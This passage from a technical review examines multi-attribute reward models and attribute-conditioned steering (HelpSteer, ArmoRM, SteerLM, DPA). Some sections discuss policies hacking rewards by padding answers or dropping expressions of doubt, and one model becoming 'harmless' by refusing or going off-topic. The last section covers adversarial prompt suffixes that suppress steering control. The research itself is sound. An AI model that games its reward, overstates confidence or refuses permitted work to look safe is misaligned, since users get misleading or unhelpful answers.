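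Part of the increase may be justified. HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings are more spread out than HelpSteer's, so it probably has more responses at the top of the scale. The kept responses also had mean ratings from 3.19 to 3.39 on HelpSteer2, close to those on HelpSteer. But more bad responses passed the threshold. With DPA-Mistral, the share of kept responses rated below 2 rose from 0.4% on the half of HelpSteer used to set the threshold to 8.0% on HelpSteer2.

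A predicted helpfulness of 3 doesn't have a fixed meaning across datasets, even if the annotators who scored the model's training data gave a 3 a fixed meaning. Developers who filter a dataset by predicted score and need a particular amount or quality of data have to check their threshold against human ratings from that dataset.

### Whether better selection produces better models

Filtering training data to raise its mean rating doesn't guarantee a better language model. A filter that compares responses across prompts can drop the prompts on which every response is poor. These may be the difficult prompts that the model would learn most from.

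Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran one preliminary test of the effect on training. They filtered a pool of preference data by raw and by centred reward, keeping 30% each time. The two selections shared only 30% of their responses. They then used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on each selection. Both models won 50% to 51% of comparisons against the model they started from, and the judges preferred neither.

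This test was very unlikely to detect a benefit. Neither selection measurably improved the model, which left little room for a difference between them. The two language models used as judges were also unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, one judge gave the same verdict on only 22% to 27% of prompts and the other on 8% to 12%. The test also compared raw with centred rewards, so it doesn't show whether data filtered by a regression model trains a better language model than data filtered by a Bradley–Terry model.

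## What the attribute scores explain about a judgement

Developers also use attribute scores to find out why a response got its reward. Someone who calls these models interpretable may be making any of three claims:

- Each score has a stated meaning. A 3 for correctness, for example, corresponds to a level that the annotation guidelines define.
- The reward splits into contributions, one per attribute, that add up to the total.
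- The scores show what the model responds to internally, so a low correctness score means that the model has picked up on an error.

The attribute scores take their meanings from the guidelines, and the reward can be split into attribute contributions by simple arithmetic, as any weighted sum can. The claim about the model's internals needs separate evidence. That claim matters most for reward hacking, because a policy exploits whatever raises the reward, regardless of what the score is called.

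In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues call regression models "somewhat interpretable" because the scores can describe a response as, say, wordy but simple. They consider models more interpretable if they write out a comparison before choosing a response, but these models were less accurate. The version that wrote full justifications scored 88.1 on RewardBench, the version trained to name only the winner scored 90.0, and the five-attribute regression model scored 92.4.

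### Splitting one reward into contributions

The table uses the weights that Nvidia recommends for its 340-billion-parameter model to score an invented response that is clear but long and partly wrong. The last column compares this response with one that gets the average HelpSteer2 rating on every attribute.

| Attribute | Weight | Predicted score | Weight × score | Average rating | Weight × difference from average |
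|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 2.87 | −0.11 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 2.0 | 1.48 | 2.96 | −0.71 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 4.0 | 1.84 | 3.64 | +0.17 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 2.0 | 0.94 | 1.70 | +0.14 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | 3.0 | −0.99 | 2.00 | −0.33 |
| **Total** | | | **4.02** | | **−0.84** |

Both splits are exact, but they lead to different explanations. Coherence contributes most to the total of 4.02, but only because nearly every response scores close to 4 on it. The comparison with an average response is more informative. This response scores 0.84 lower, mainly because of its errors and its length. The natural way to explain why one response beat another is to compare their scores attribute by attribute.

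An attribute's percentage of the total score is especially unreliable. Grading from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4 would change every attribute's share but not the ranking of responses.

How the reward is split among the attributes also depends on weights that the data barely determine. Moving weight between helpfulness and correctness hardly changes the reward, but it changes which of the two appears to be the reason for a low reward.

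Wang and colleagues motivate ArmoRM's design with a hypothetical reward that is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. A developer who saw this split could recognise the bias towards length and base the reward entirely on helpfulness. That would only work if the helpfulness score didn't itself rise with length.

### Length bias inside the quality scores

Nvidia's researchers argue that a model that predicts verbosity separately can learn to distinguish length from quality. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, one extra point of verbosity is associated with only about 0.1 extra points of helpfulness, so the ratings provide little basis for rewarding length.

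But the training doesn't prevent it either. The squared-error loss compares each output with its own rating, and no term penalises a helpfulness score for following length. Suppose a model predicts helpfulness perfectly, except that it adds 0.2 points for each point of verbosity above the average. With a standard deviation of 0.76 for verbosity, this raises the average squared error for helpfulness by only 0.2² × 0.76² = 0.023, while the helpfulness ratings have a variance of 1.61. The bias would hardly show in the loss, but a policy could still exploit it by adding text.

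A contribution split would then be misleading. Suppose padding an answer raises its verbosity score by 1 and its helpfulness and correctness scores by 0.3 each. With the weights in the table, the quality scores add 0.31 to the reward and verbosity subtracts 0.33. The split makes the answer look better but longer, although the only change was padding.

Separating length from quality reliably may need an explicit training objective. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier reward model, ODIN, with two heads, one trained to correlate with response length and the other trained not to. The quality head's correlation with length fell to almost zero, and the model largely kept its accuracy. But the paper also cites a 2025 test by Bu and colleagues in which this kind of separation lowered accuracy and more than doubled the error rate on prompts where annotators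 preferred the longer answer.

A direct test of length bias would lengthen a response without changing its content and check each of the reward model's outputs separately. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built material suited to such a test from school mathematics questions. Each question has a wrong answer (184 words on average), a short correct answer (171) and a long correct answer (477). An unbiased reward model should prefer the short and long correct answers to the wrong one equally often.

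All five models tested showed a significant length bias. An older model gave long answers higher scores, while several newer ones penalised length so strongly that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. None of the five predicts separate attributes, so the results don't show whether a correctness or helpfulness score has the same problem. Scoring the same answers with a multi-attribute model could test this, because a correctness score should stay the same when only the length changes.

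ArmoRM did poorly in Peng and colleagues' test of whether style and length mislead a reward model, despite its correction for verbosity. Style may account for some of the errors. The result is for the overall reward and doesn't show which of the 19 outputs contributed to the errors.

A correction like ArmoRM's can also reduce the correlation between reward and length over a whole dataset without reducing it among responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested a different method, which estimates how reward changes with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04 over all responses to a set of general requests, but rose from 0.10 to 0.12 among responses to the same prompt. Best-of-n sampling only compares responses to the same prompt, so the correction did not remove the bias that affects which response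 is chosen. ArmoRM's correction also targets the correlation over a whole dataset, but Lamparth and colleagues did not test it.

### The reasons annotators give

Even accurate attribute scores explain little if people judge responses by other criteria. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* explained why they preferred one response, and Wang and colleagues analysed 6,618 of these justifications, one per pair. They first counted words related to each attribute among the 500 most frequent words. Then they used a language model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, to identify which attributes each justification discussed.

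| Attribute | Justifications with a related keyword | Justifications that discuss it, according to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% |

The keyword count misses most discussions because annotators can describe a quality in many ways. Both methods rank helpfulness and correctness well ahead of the other attributes and complexity last.

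Wang and colleagues also checked the justifications for 24 other factors. In 90.1% of justifications, annotators mentioned a factor close to one of the five attributes, such as relevance or informativeness. They mentioned a stylistic trait such as friendliness or persuasiveness in 5.9%, and said that a response agreed with the user or matched the prompt's writing style in 1.4%.

The attributes therefore cover most of the reasons these annotators gave. But the annotators had just graded both responses on the same five attributes, which probably influenced what they wrote. Their guidelines also told them to prioritise following instructions, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Formatting has no attribute of its own, and the keyword analysis counted words such as "bulleted" under coherence.

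People's stated reasons may also omit things that influenced them. Annotators mentioned how authoritative or assertive a response was in only 0.3% of justifications. But Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues in which people were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. If this happened in HelpSteer2, assertive answers got correctness grades that were too high, and a regression model trained on them would learn to score assertive answers as more correct.

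The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is low probably because extra length improved some answers and made others worse. Length did matter to annotators, who discussed it in almost a quarter of their justifications. Complexity came up in only 8.0% of justifications but has a higher weight than helpfulness in the table of contributions above, so an attribute that contributes a lot to the reward is not necessarily one that people would give as a reason.

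### Looking inside ArmoRM

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying the internals of reward models and applies it to ArmoRM and a Skywork model trained on comparisons. Both models have 32 layers, each with an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Each part adds to the last token's vector. The reward is a weighted sum of that vector's entries, so it is exactly the sum of contributions from the 64 parts, the initial vector and a constant.

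This is the same arithmetic as the split by attribute, and Nadaf tested whether it identifies causes. While the model processed the preferred response, Nadaf replaced one part's output with its output for the rejected response and measured how much the reward changed. If contributions identified causes, replacing the parts with the largest contributions would change the reward most.

A part's contribution to the reward did not predict the effect of replacing its output. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, the last layer's feed-forward part contributed the most, 5.6 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the first layer's feed-forward output changed the reward by 30.3 points. Nadaf's explanation is that other parts can compensate for a late change, while every later layer depends on the early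 ones.

The evidence covers only three pairs of responses per model, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. These labels describe the RewardBench comparisons, so the test did not examine ArmoRM's outputs of the same names. By default, the library represents ArmoRM's reward as a plain average of its 19 objectives, without the gating network. The experiment shows that an exact split need not identify causes, but not how often a split by attribute misleads.

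Nadaf found one sign of specialisation. The ten parts with the largest contributions varied more between types of comparison in ArmoRM than in Skywork. The overlap between these sets, where 1 means identical, was 0.43 to 0.67 for ArmoRM and 0.82 to 1.00 for Skywork. Nadaf links this to ArmoRM's multiple objectives, but the finding relies on the same contributions that did not predict causal effects.

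Nadaf's tests for length bias are inconclusive. In three pairs of short and long answers, ArmoRM scored both lengths about equally on average, and Skywork scored the shorter answers higher. But shifting Skywork's internal vectors in a direction associated with verbose text raised its reward, which suggests a bias toward longer answers. The same shift slightly lowered ArmoRM's reward.

ArmoRM is also a poor guide to the internals of other attribute models. Its language model stayed frozen, so training on attributes could not have reorganised its internals. It could have done so in the HelpSteer2 models, which Nadaf did not study.

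### Gating weights as explanations

ArmoRM uses the same gating weights for every response to a prompt, so an attribute's effect on which response wins depends on both its weight and how much the responses' scores on it differ. The attribute with the largest weight may therefore not be the one that decides the outcome. Suppose safety has a weight of 0.6 and the responses differ by 0.01 on it, while helpfulness has a weight of 0.2 and they differ by 0.10. Safety then contributes 0.006 to the gap in reward, and helpfulness contributes 0.020.

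*Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a model with 20 "experts", small scoring heads that a gating network combines. Training used only comparisons, so the experts had no names or ratings. To find out what each expert does, the researchers picked the examples on which it stood out and had a language model describe what those examples had in common. They compared picking examples by gating weight, by the gap between the expert's two scores, and by the product of the weight and the gap.

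| Examples picked by | Expert and full model prefer the same response | Removing the expert reverses the model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gating weight | 77.9% | 8.3% |
| Score gap | 85.6% | 7.5% |
| Product of both | 93.4% | 7.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the product gives the more faithful explanation. The product scores higher on agreement partly by construction, because an expert that contributes a lot to the reward gap will usually agree with the total. Removing an expert tests its influence more directly, and on that test the product did no better than gating weights. The experiment therefore adds little causal evidence to the arithmetic argument.

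Different heads don't necessarily measure different things. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training gave five experts almost equal weights on every prompt, and that the experts' score gaps had an average correlation of 0.59. Adding penalties for evenly spread weights and for similar experts, along with a term that kept all the experts in use, reduced this correlation to 0.01, while accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

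These results apply only indirectly to rated attributes, which have separate labels from the start. But separate labels help only to the extent that the ratings differ, and the helpfulness and correctness ratings hardly differ.

### When a length penalty shifts the bias

A developer who sees that verbosity contributes too much to the reward might add a length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues show that this can make a policy worse in another way. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The reward was a Skywork model's score minus a penalty for each token.

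With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy saved words by dropping expressions of doubt, which reward models tend to penalise. Fein and colleagues found this bias in five reward models, including the one used here. The models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. But Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward depended more on confidence after training, and they tested only one policy and one reward model.

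That reward model has a single output, so the experiment doesn't show that a negative weight on predicted verbosity would have the same effect. Lamparth and colleagues' survey of 30 works on reducing bias lists ArmoRM and HelpSteer as undetermined, because neither isolated the effect of its method on a trained policy or measured whether other biases grew.

One recommendation is to measure length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the trained policy's responses. HelpSteer's five attributes include neither confidence nor sycophancy, so a developer who watches only the attribute scores could miss both.

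## Steering a language model with attribute scores

SteerLM puts attribute scores into a language model's input, so that a user can ask for a short, simple answer or a long, expert one. Dong and colleagues designed it because RLHF training is complicated and builds in values that users can't change afterwards. A SteerLM model learns what responses with different scores look like, and the user chooses the scores when using it.

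### The four steps

In *HelpSteer*, Wang and colleagues describe the method in four steps:

1. **Train an attribute predictor.** This is the regression model from the earlier sections, trained on responses that people have graded.
2. **Label a dataset.** The predictor scores every response in a large collection of conversations, including those that no annotator has graded.
3. **Fine-tune on the labelled data.** A language model learns to write each response given the prompt and the response's scores.
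4. **Sample and retrain.** The fine-tuned model writes new responses, and the best and most varied of them become additional training data.

The scores enter the model as ordinary text. If someone asks "What is gravity?", the model might receive the question followed by a string of scores, and then write its answer. The string could end like this:

`helpfulness:4,correctness:4,coherence:4,complexity:1,verbosity:1`

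These five attributes come from HelpSteer. Before them, the string has scores for four attributes from OpenAssistant (quality, toxicity, humour and creativity). During training, the string holds the scores that the predictor gave the actual response. When the model is in use, the developer or user fills in the scores. They can request a long answer in expert language by changing the last two numbers to 4.

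The training loss is the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the scores a are part of the input:

loss = −Σ_t log P(y_t | x, a, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here y_t is the t-th token of the response. The scores change what the model learns from bad examples. If the data contain a response with a factual error, ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate it. SteerLM trains the model to write such a response when the string contains `correctness:1`, so the example helps the model learn the difference between low and high correctness. However, asking for `correctness:4` can't supply facts that the model never learned.

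NVIDIA contrasts this method with RLHF in its training tutorial, since RLHF gives feedback on the model's own responses. Steps 1 to 3 of the method use only existing responses. Step 4 adds responses from the model itself, but Wang and colleagues dropped it for HelpSteer because it brought little improvement.

### What the labels added in HelpSteer

Wang and colleagues used a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters as the predictor and fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version on OpenAssistant conversations. A larger predictor had shown little benefit in early trials. In use, they set every attribute to 4 except creativity, humour and toxicity, which they set to 0. They compared the result with several other ways of training the same base model:

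| Model | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | 7.54 | 56.1% | 1,193 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no labels | 6.29 | 49.3% | 604 |
| PPO on HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 50.4% | 832 |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 6.94 | 50.2% | 788 |
| DPO on OpenAssistant | 6.98 | 50.2% | 835 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 6.86 | 52.8% | 1,351 |

TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and the score is the share of probability the model assigns to the true answers. In November 2023, the highest MT-Bench score of any open model trained without data from a stronger model was 7.54. PPO came closest but needed about five times as much computation.

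SteerLM's training with attribute labels raised the MT-Bench score by 1.25 points over plain supervised fine-tuning on the same conversations without the labels. It also doubled the length of the responses, because the developers had asked for maximum verbosity, and GPT-4 as a judge tends to favour long answers. Length doesn't explain everything, since Llama 2 Chat wrote even longer responses and scored lower. But the comparison didn't include a SteerLM model with ordinary-length answers, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from length.

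Human readers also preferred SteerLM. Twelve volunteers ranked responses to the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench without knowing which model wrote them. SteerLM won 57.5% of its comparisons with Llama 2 Chat and 62.9% of those with the PPO model. Agreement among the volunteers was only fair (kappa = 0.38).

Wang and colleagues then removed labels to find out which ones mattered. The model scored 6.90 with only the four OpenAssistant attributes and 7.36 with only the five HelpSteer attributes. Leaving out a single HelpSteer attribute lowered the score to between 6.92 and 7.17, and leaving out correctness lowered it most.

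They also report that removing an attribute worsens the measure that corresponds to it, and take this as a sign that the model uses each attribute separately. The results support this for complexity, since removing it lowered the reading level of the responses more than removing any other attribute. The support is weak for correctness. Removing the correctness label lowered the TruthfulQA score from 56.1% to 54.7%, but removing the verbosity label lowered it to 52.2%. Removing the coherence label also reduced their measure of coherence less than removing the verbosity, helpfulness or correctness label did.

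### How far the output moved

These results all come from one setting of the scores. To test how well the scores control the output, Wang and colleagues varied the two style attributes, verbosity and complexity, one at a time. Raising the verbosity score increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the complexity score increased the reading level from 8.5 to 9.1 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates the US school grade needed to understand a text.

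The first effect is large, but the second is only about half a school grade, even though the attribute is meant to range from children's language to an expert's. Flesch-Kincaid is based only on counts of syllables, words and sentences, so it may not reflect a change in content. In the published example, the simple answer to "What is gravity?" mentions planets and tides, while the complex one mentions the curvature of spacetime.

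Neither test shows whether annotators would give a 2 to a response generated with a requested score of 2, or whether changing one attribute also changes the others. For example, a longer answer may also be more complex or more complete. Wang and colleagues did not vary the three quality attributes. Controlling these is less obviously useful, since few people want a less correct answer, but low scores can be used to make training data. Wang and colleagues generated some of the responses in HelpSteer2 using SteerLM models with randomly chosen scores, to make the responses more varied.

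### SteerLM 2.0: training towards the requested scores

SteerLM trains the language model to make existing responses likely given their attribute scores. The loss doesn't measure whether the model's own responses match the requested scores, so it doesn't penalise the model for writing a wordy answer after `verbosity:1`. *HelpSteer2* introduced SteerLM 2.0 to address this by using the reward model to score the responses that the language model writes.

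#### The target distribution

The starting point is an ordinary language model without score labels, which gives response y to prompt x the probability P(y | x). The reward model supplies P(a | x, y), the probability that this response would get the scores a. Bayes' rule combines them into the probability of a response given both the prompt and the requested scores:

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

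The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Bayes' rule also divides by the overall probability of the scores a for this prompt, but that number is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect their relative probabilities. The rule makes each of the ordinary model's responses more or less likely according to how well it fits the requested scores.

A regression head predicts one number per attribute, and the formula needs a probability for each grade. Wang and colleagues convert one into the other with a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1. They divide the predicted score by 4 to get r and set

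α = 24r and β = 24 − α

A predicted score of 3 gives r = 0.75, α = 18 and β = 6. The curve's mean is r, and the total of 24 sets its width. Wang and colleagues chose 24 to match the spread in the training data. The probability of a grade is the area under the curve in that grade's interval. If the intervals meet halfway between grades, the curve for a predicted 3 gives these probabilities:

| Grade | Interval | Probability |
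|---|---|---|
| 2 or lower | Below 0.625 | 8.6% |
| 3 | 0.625 to 0.875 | 85.5% |
| 4 | Above 0.875 | 5.9% |

A predicted score of 3.5 gives grade 4 a probability of 56.2%. For a request of `helpfulness:4`, a response with a predicted score of 3.5 therefore gets about 9.6 times the weight of one with a score of 3.

The width depends only on the predicted score, so the formula treats the reward model as equally reliable on all responses with the same score. The formula also fails for predictions at or beyond the ends of the scale, such as 4.2, which have to be moved back inside it.

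#### The update

The next task is to train a model Q(y | a, x) to match the target. Wang and colleagues minimise the KL divergence from the target to Q, which amounts to raising the log-probability of responses drawn from the target. Drawing such responses directly is impractical, because it would mean scoring every possible text. They draw them from the original SteerLM model Q′ instead and correct for the difference with importance weights:

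w_i = P(a | x, y_i) · P(y_i | x) / Q′(y_i | a, x)

A response gets a high weight if it fits the request and if the ordinary model finds it more likely than Q′ does. Dividing each weight by the total for that prompt gives weights w′_i that add up to 1. A second set, b′_i, does the same for the current model, starting from b_i = Q(y_i | a, x) / Q′(y_i | a, x). The gradient of the loss is then approximately

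−Σ_i (w′_i − b′_i) · ∇ log Q(y_i | a, x)

Training moves the model against this gradient, which raises the probability of responses whose share is larger under the target than under the current model and lowers the probability of the others. Subtracting b′_i doesn't change the update on average but makes it less noisy.

For example, two responses sampled for a `helpfulness:4` request might have predicted scores of 3.5 and 3. If the ordinary model and Q′ each assign both responses the same probability, the target shares are 0.905 and 0.095. Training starts with Q equal to Q′, so the current shares are 0.5 each. The first update raises the first response's probability with a weight of 0.405 and lowers the second's with the same weight. These weights shrink as the model approaches the target ratio of 9.6 to 1.

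Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, trained on them, and repeated the process once with the improved model. Ten samples are few for this kind of correction, because the probability of a long response is a product of hundreds of token probabilities. The ratio between two models' probabilities can therefore vary enormously, and one response can receive nearly all of the weight.

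SteerLM 2.0 is also open to reward hacking, since it learns to satisfy the reward model.

#### One request, so a test of quality

Wang and colleagues mention that sampling many combinations of scores would teach the model to follow many different requests, but they trained and tested with only one: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. They lowered the last two from HelpSteer's setting of 4 because HelpSteer2's responses are about three times as long, and the lower setting gave better answers.

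With a single request, SteerLM 2.0 is close to ordinary reinforcement learning. The ideal policy for RLHF with a KL penalty of strength 1 is proportional to P(y | x) · exp(reward), and setting the reward to log P(a | x, y) gives SteerLM 2.0's target. An advantage of this reward over a weighted sum of attributes is that it can favour a middle value. A request for `verbosity:2` favours responses near 2 over both shorter and longer ones, whereas a weight on verbosity always favours either longer responses or shorter ones.

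The published results therefore measure how good the responses are. They don't show whether SteerLM 2.0 follows requested scores more closely than the original method, as it was designed to do. To test this, researchers could request every level of an attribute, have people grade the responses, and compare the grades with the requested scores.

### DPO, PPO and SteerLM with the same reward model

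Wang and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 reward model to train Llama 3 70B with several methods. Most of the training used Daring Anteater, a set of 100,000 mostly synthetic conversations. For iterative DPO and PPO, they combined the attribute scores into the weighted sum described earlier.

| Training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
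| Supervised fine-tuning only | 7.96 | 60.3% | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO on HelpSteer2 | 8.04 | 63.2% | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 63.3% | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3% | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 59.2% | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, first round | 8.24 | 59.1% | 31.1 | 38.8 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 59.1% | 29.9 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 8.16 | 61.8% | 34.4 | 41.1 |

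SteerLM 2.0 has the highest MT-Bench score, and iterative DPO leads on Arena Hard and TruthfulQA. Of the models trained with HelpSteer2, the PPO model does best on AlpacaEval 2. (A stronger GPT-4 version judged these MT-Bench answers than those in the first HelpSteer paper, so 8.28 and 7.54 are not comparable.)

Wang and colleagues suggest that SteerLM 2.0 leads because MT-Bench questions often contain several requirements, and it learns by comparing ten similar responses that differ in small mistakes. Iterative DPO also samples ten responses but keeps only the best and the worst. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by giving SteerLM 2.0 only two responses per prompt.

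The lead on MT-Bench is also narrow. SteerLM 2.0 scores 0.11 points above the original SteerLM on the benchmark's 80 questions, and the team consulted MT-Bench when choosing which saved version of each model to report. On the other three benchmarks, SteerLM 2.0 scores below plain supervised fine-tuning, although the deficits on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena Hard could be due to chance. Iterative DPO scores 3.4 points above SteerLM 2.0 on Arena Hard, and their 95% intervals overlap.

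PPO's score on TruthfulQA fell from 60.3% to 56.3%, even though correctness had the largest weight in its reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO changed the model in a way that hurt its multiple-choice performance, because HelpSteer2 contains few multiple-choice prompts. TruthfulQA measures how the model distributes probability over given options, while the reward model scored only freely written answers. The models trained with DPO on HelpSteer2 improved on TruthfulQA. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the close correlation between helpfulness and correctness, which means that the more helpful response in a training pair is usually also the more correct one.

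The table can't show which algorithm makes the best use of attribute scores, because the methods also differed in their training data. PPO used HelpSteer2's prompts, while iterative DPO and SteerLM 2.0 used Daring Anteater's. The first DPO model learned directly from human grades, without the reward model.

A smaller experiment shows that score labels help most when the training responses vary in quality. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on OpenAssistant alone, where volunteers wrote responses of very uneven quality, adding SteerLM labels raised the MT-Bench score from 6.75 to 7.44. On Daring Anteater, where a strong language model wrote most of the responses, adding the labels raised the score only from 7.96 to 8.17. Nearly all of those responses were already good, so labels that separate good responses from bad ones were less useful.

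### Directional Preference Alignment: asking for a trade-off

A user of SteerLM can request a combination of scores that no response could get. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. It may be impossible to summarize a whole play helpfully in so few words, in which case SteerLM's training data contains no example that matches the request, and its output is unpredictable.

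Their alternative, Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), asks for a trade-off between attributes and names no target scores. The user gives a weight for each attribute, scaled so that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The weights form a vector v, which points in a direction in the space of attribute scores. The reward is a weighted sum like those used for PPO and DPO, but each user chooses the weights, and one language model serves all of them. The direction v = (0.8, −0.6) for helpfulness and verbosity asks for helpful answers and penalises length. Here is an invented example with scores from 0 to 100:

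| | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Reward for (1, 0) | Reward for (0.8, −0.6) | Reward for (0.6, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 70 | 60 | **70** | 20 | −6 |
| Medium answer | 60 | 40 | 60 | **24** | 4 |
| Short answer | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | **8** |

Each direction selects a different answer. One response in any set of possible responses always has the highest reward, so every direction can be satisfied.

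Training alternates between two steps. First, the developers draw a prompt and a random direction, and state the direction as numbers in the language model's system prompt. The model writes several responses, and the developers keep the one with the highest reward for that direction. Then they fine-tune the model on the prompts, directions and chosen responses. Unlike the original SteerLM, this procedure scores the model's own output against the requested direction in every round.

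Wang, Lin and colleagues trained a multi-attribute regression model on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, then used it to fine-tune Mistral-7B for helpfulness and verbosity. They report that users could control the trade-off between these attributes and that the fine-tuned model was competitive with DPO. The experiments covered only these two attributes and one language model.

"Reward soups" also let the user choose a trade-off between attributes, by training a separate language model for each attribute and averaging the models' weights in proportions that the user sets. This requires storing one model per attribute and computing a new average for each new preference, whereas DPA uses a single model and changes the prompt.

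A direction can't express everything that a score request can. A user can't use one to request medium length itself, only a trade-off between attributes that may produce it. Because a direction defines a weighted sum of the scores, it can also rank lopsided responses above a balanced one, whereas a SteerLM user can request the balanced scores directly.

The objection about impossible requests applies less to SteerLM 2.0, which appeared four months later. Its Beta curves give every grade some probability, so even when no response satisfies a request well, the target distribution exists and favours the plausible responses that come closest. This follows from the formula, but training used only one request and so could not test it. The original SteerLM also did well on MT-Bench with at least one unusual request. HelpSteer's default set both complexity and verbosity to 4, though annotators' averages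 in that dataset were 1.4 and 1.5.

### Numbers against words

SteerLM expresses scores as digits, so a language model has to learn from the fine-tuning data what `helpful:2` means. It has already learned a good deal about the phrase "very helpful" from pretraining. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala et al., 2024) tested whether words work better than digits.

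Researchers compared their method, ALT, with a SteerLM baseline by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on requests from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. GPT-3.5 sorted each response into one of four categories, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". ALT put the category's name before the prompt, while the SteerLM baseline used the same categories translated into strings such as `harmful:0,helpful:2`. Both methods ran for 20 rounds, in which the model wrote responses, GPT-3.5 labelled them and training continued.

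With words, the number of responses in the best category rose by 49% and the number of harmful ones fell by half. With digits, harmful responses also became rarer, but the model did this by being less helpful, for example by refusing or giving an unrelated answer. The share of responses didn't increase in either of the two helpful categories.

The model trained with digits also reached a very large perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the original fine-tuned model. ALT's perplexity stayed close to that of a model trained with DPO. High perplexity alone doesn't prove that responses are bad, because the responses that human annotators preferred in this dataset had a perplexity of about 190. But a published sample points to a real problem. When a user asked for ideas for a shampoo prank on a sister, the model trained with digits said several times that the sister was not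 a living person.

Both versions used the same labeller and categories, so the experiment isolates the effect of wording well. It is a weaker test of SteerLM. Abadal Lloret and colleagues replaced the trained attribute predictor with GPT-3.5, used two coarse attributes, and ran 20 rounds of sampling, whereas the original method uses one large fine-tuning run and an optional round of sampling. They also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which could have limited the rise in perplexity. ALT also omitted the penalty and stayed stable, so the missing penalty can't fully explain the rise. The experiment used no HelpSteer data, and Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter SteerLM models showed no comparable breakdown with digits.

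### Control that survives hostile prompts

Because SteerLM's scores are part of the text that the model reads, other text in the prompt can counteract them. *Steerable by Design* tests how serious this problem is. Its own model, Mancelle-3B, receives control signals through a separate encoder that the language model can read from but can't change. Training with these signals starts in pretraining, so the model learns early to rely on them.

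The SteerLM-style baseline is a Pythia model of similar size, fine-tuned on 353,283 conversations in which a given concept had shaped the response. Each prompt started with a list of up to four attributes, each with a level from 0 to 10. The attributes were topics and themes, such as electrical circuits, taken from patterns in another language model's internal activity. A second baseline was trained on nearly the same conversations, with an ordinary written instruction instead of the list.

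A language model judged from 0 to 2 how strongly each response showed the requested concept. The researchers then let two kinds of attacker add suffixes to the prompt to suppress the concept. One was a language model that proposed and refined the suffixes, and the other was a model trained with reinforcement learning to write them.

| Method | Concept score, no attack | Share of score left after suffix search | Concepts suppressed by trained attacker |
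|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, SteerLM-style scores | 1.13 | 73% | 11 of 33 |
| Pythia, written instruction | 1.61 | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Mancelle-3B, signal from examples | 1.31 | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, signal from a description | 1.14 | 88% | 1 of 33 |

Without an attack, the SteerLM-style model was about as steerable as Mancelle-3B when both started from a one-sentence description of the concept. Mancelle-3B reached its higher score of 1.31 only when it had a set of example texts for each concept. The written-instruction baseline steered more strongly than any other method, which fits the finding that words work better than digits. But it had an advantage because its instructions had the same form in training and testing.

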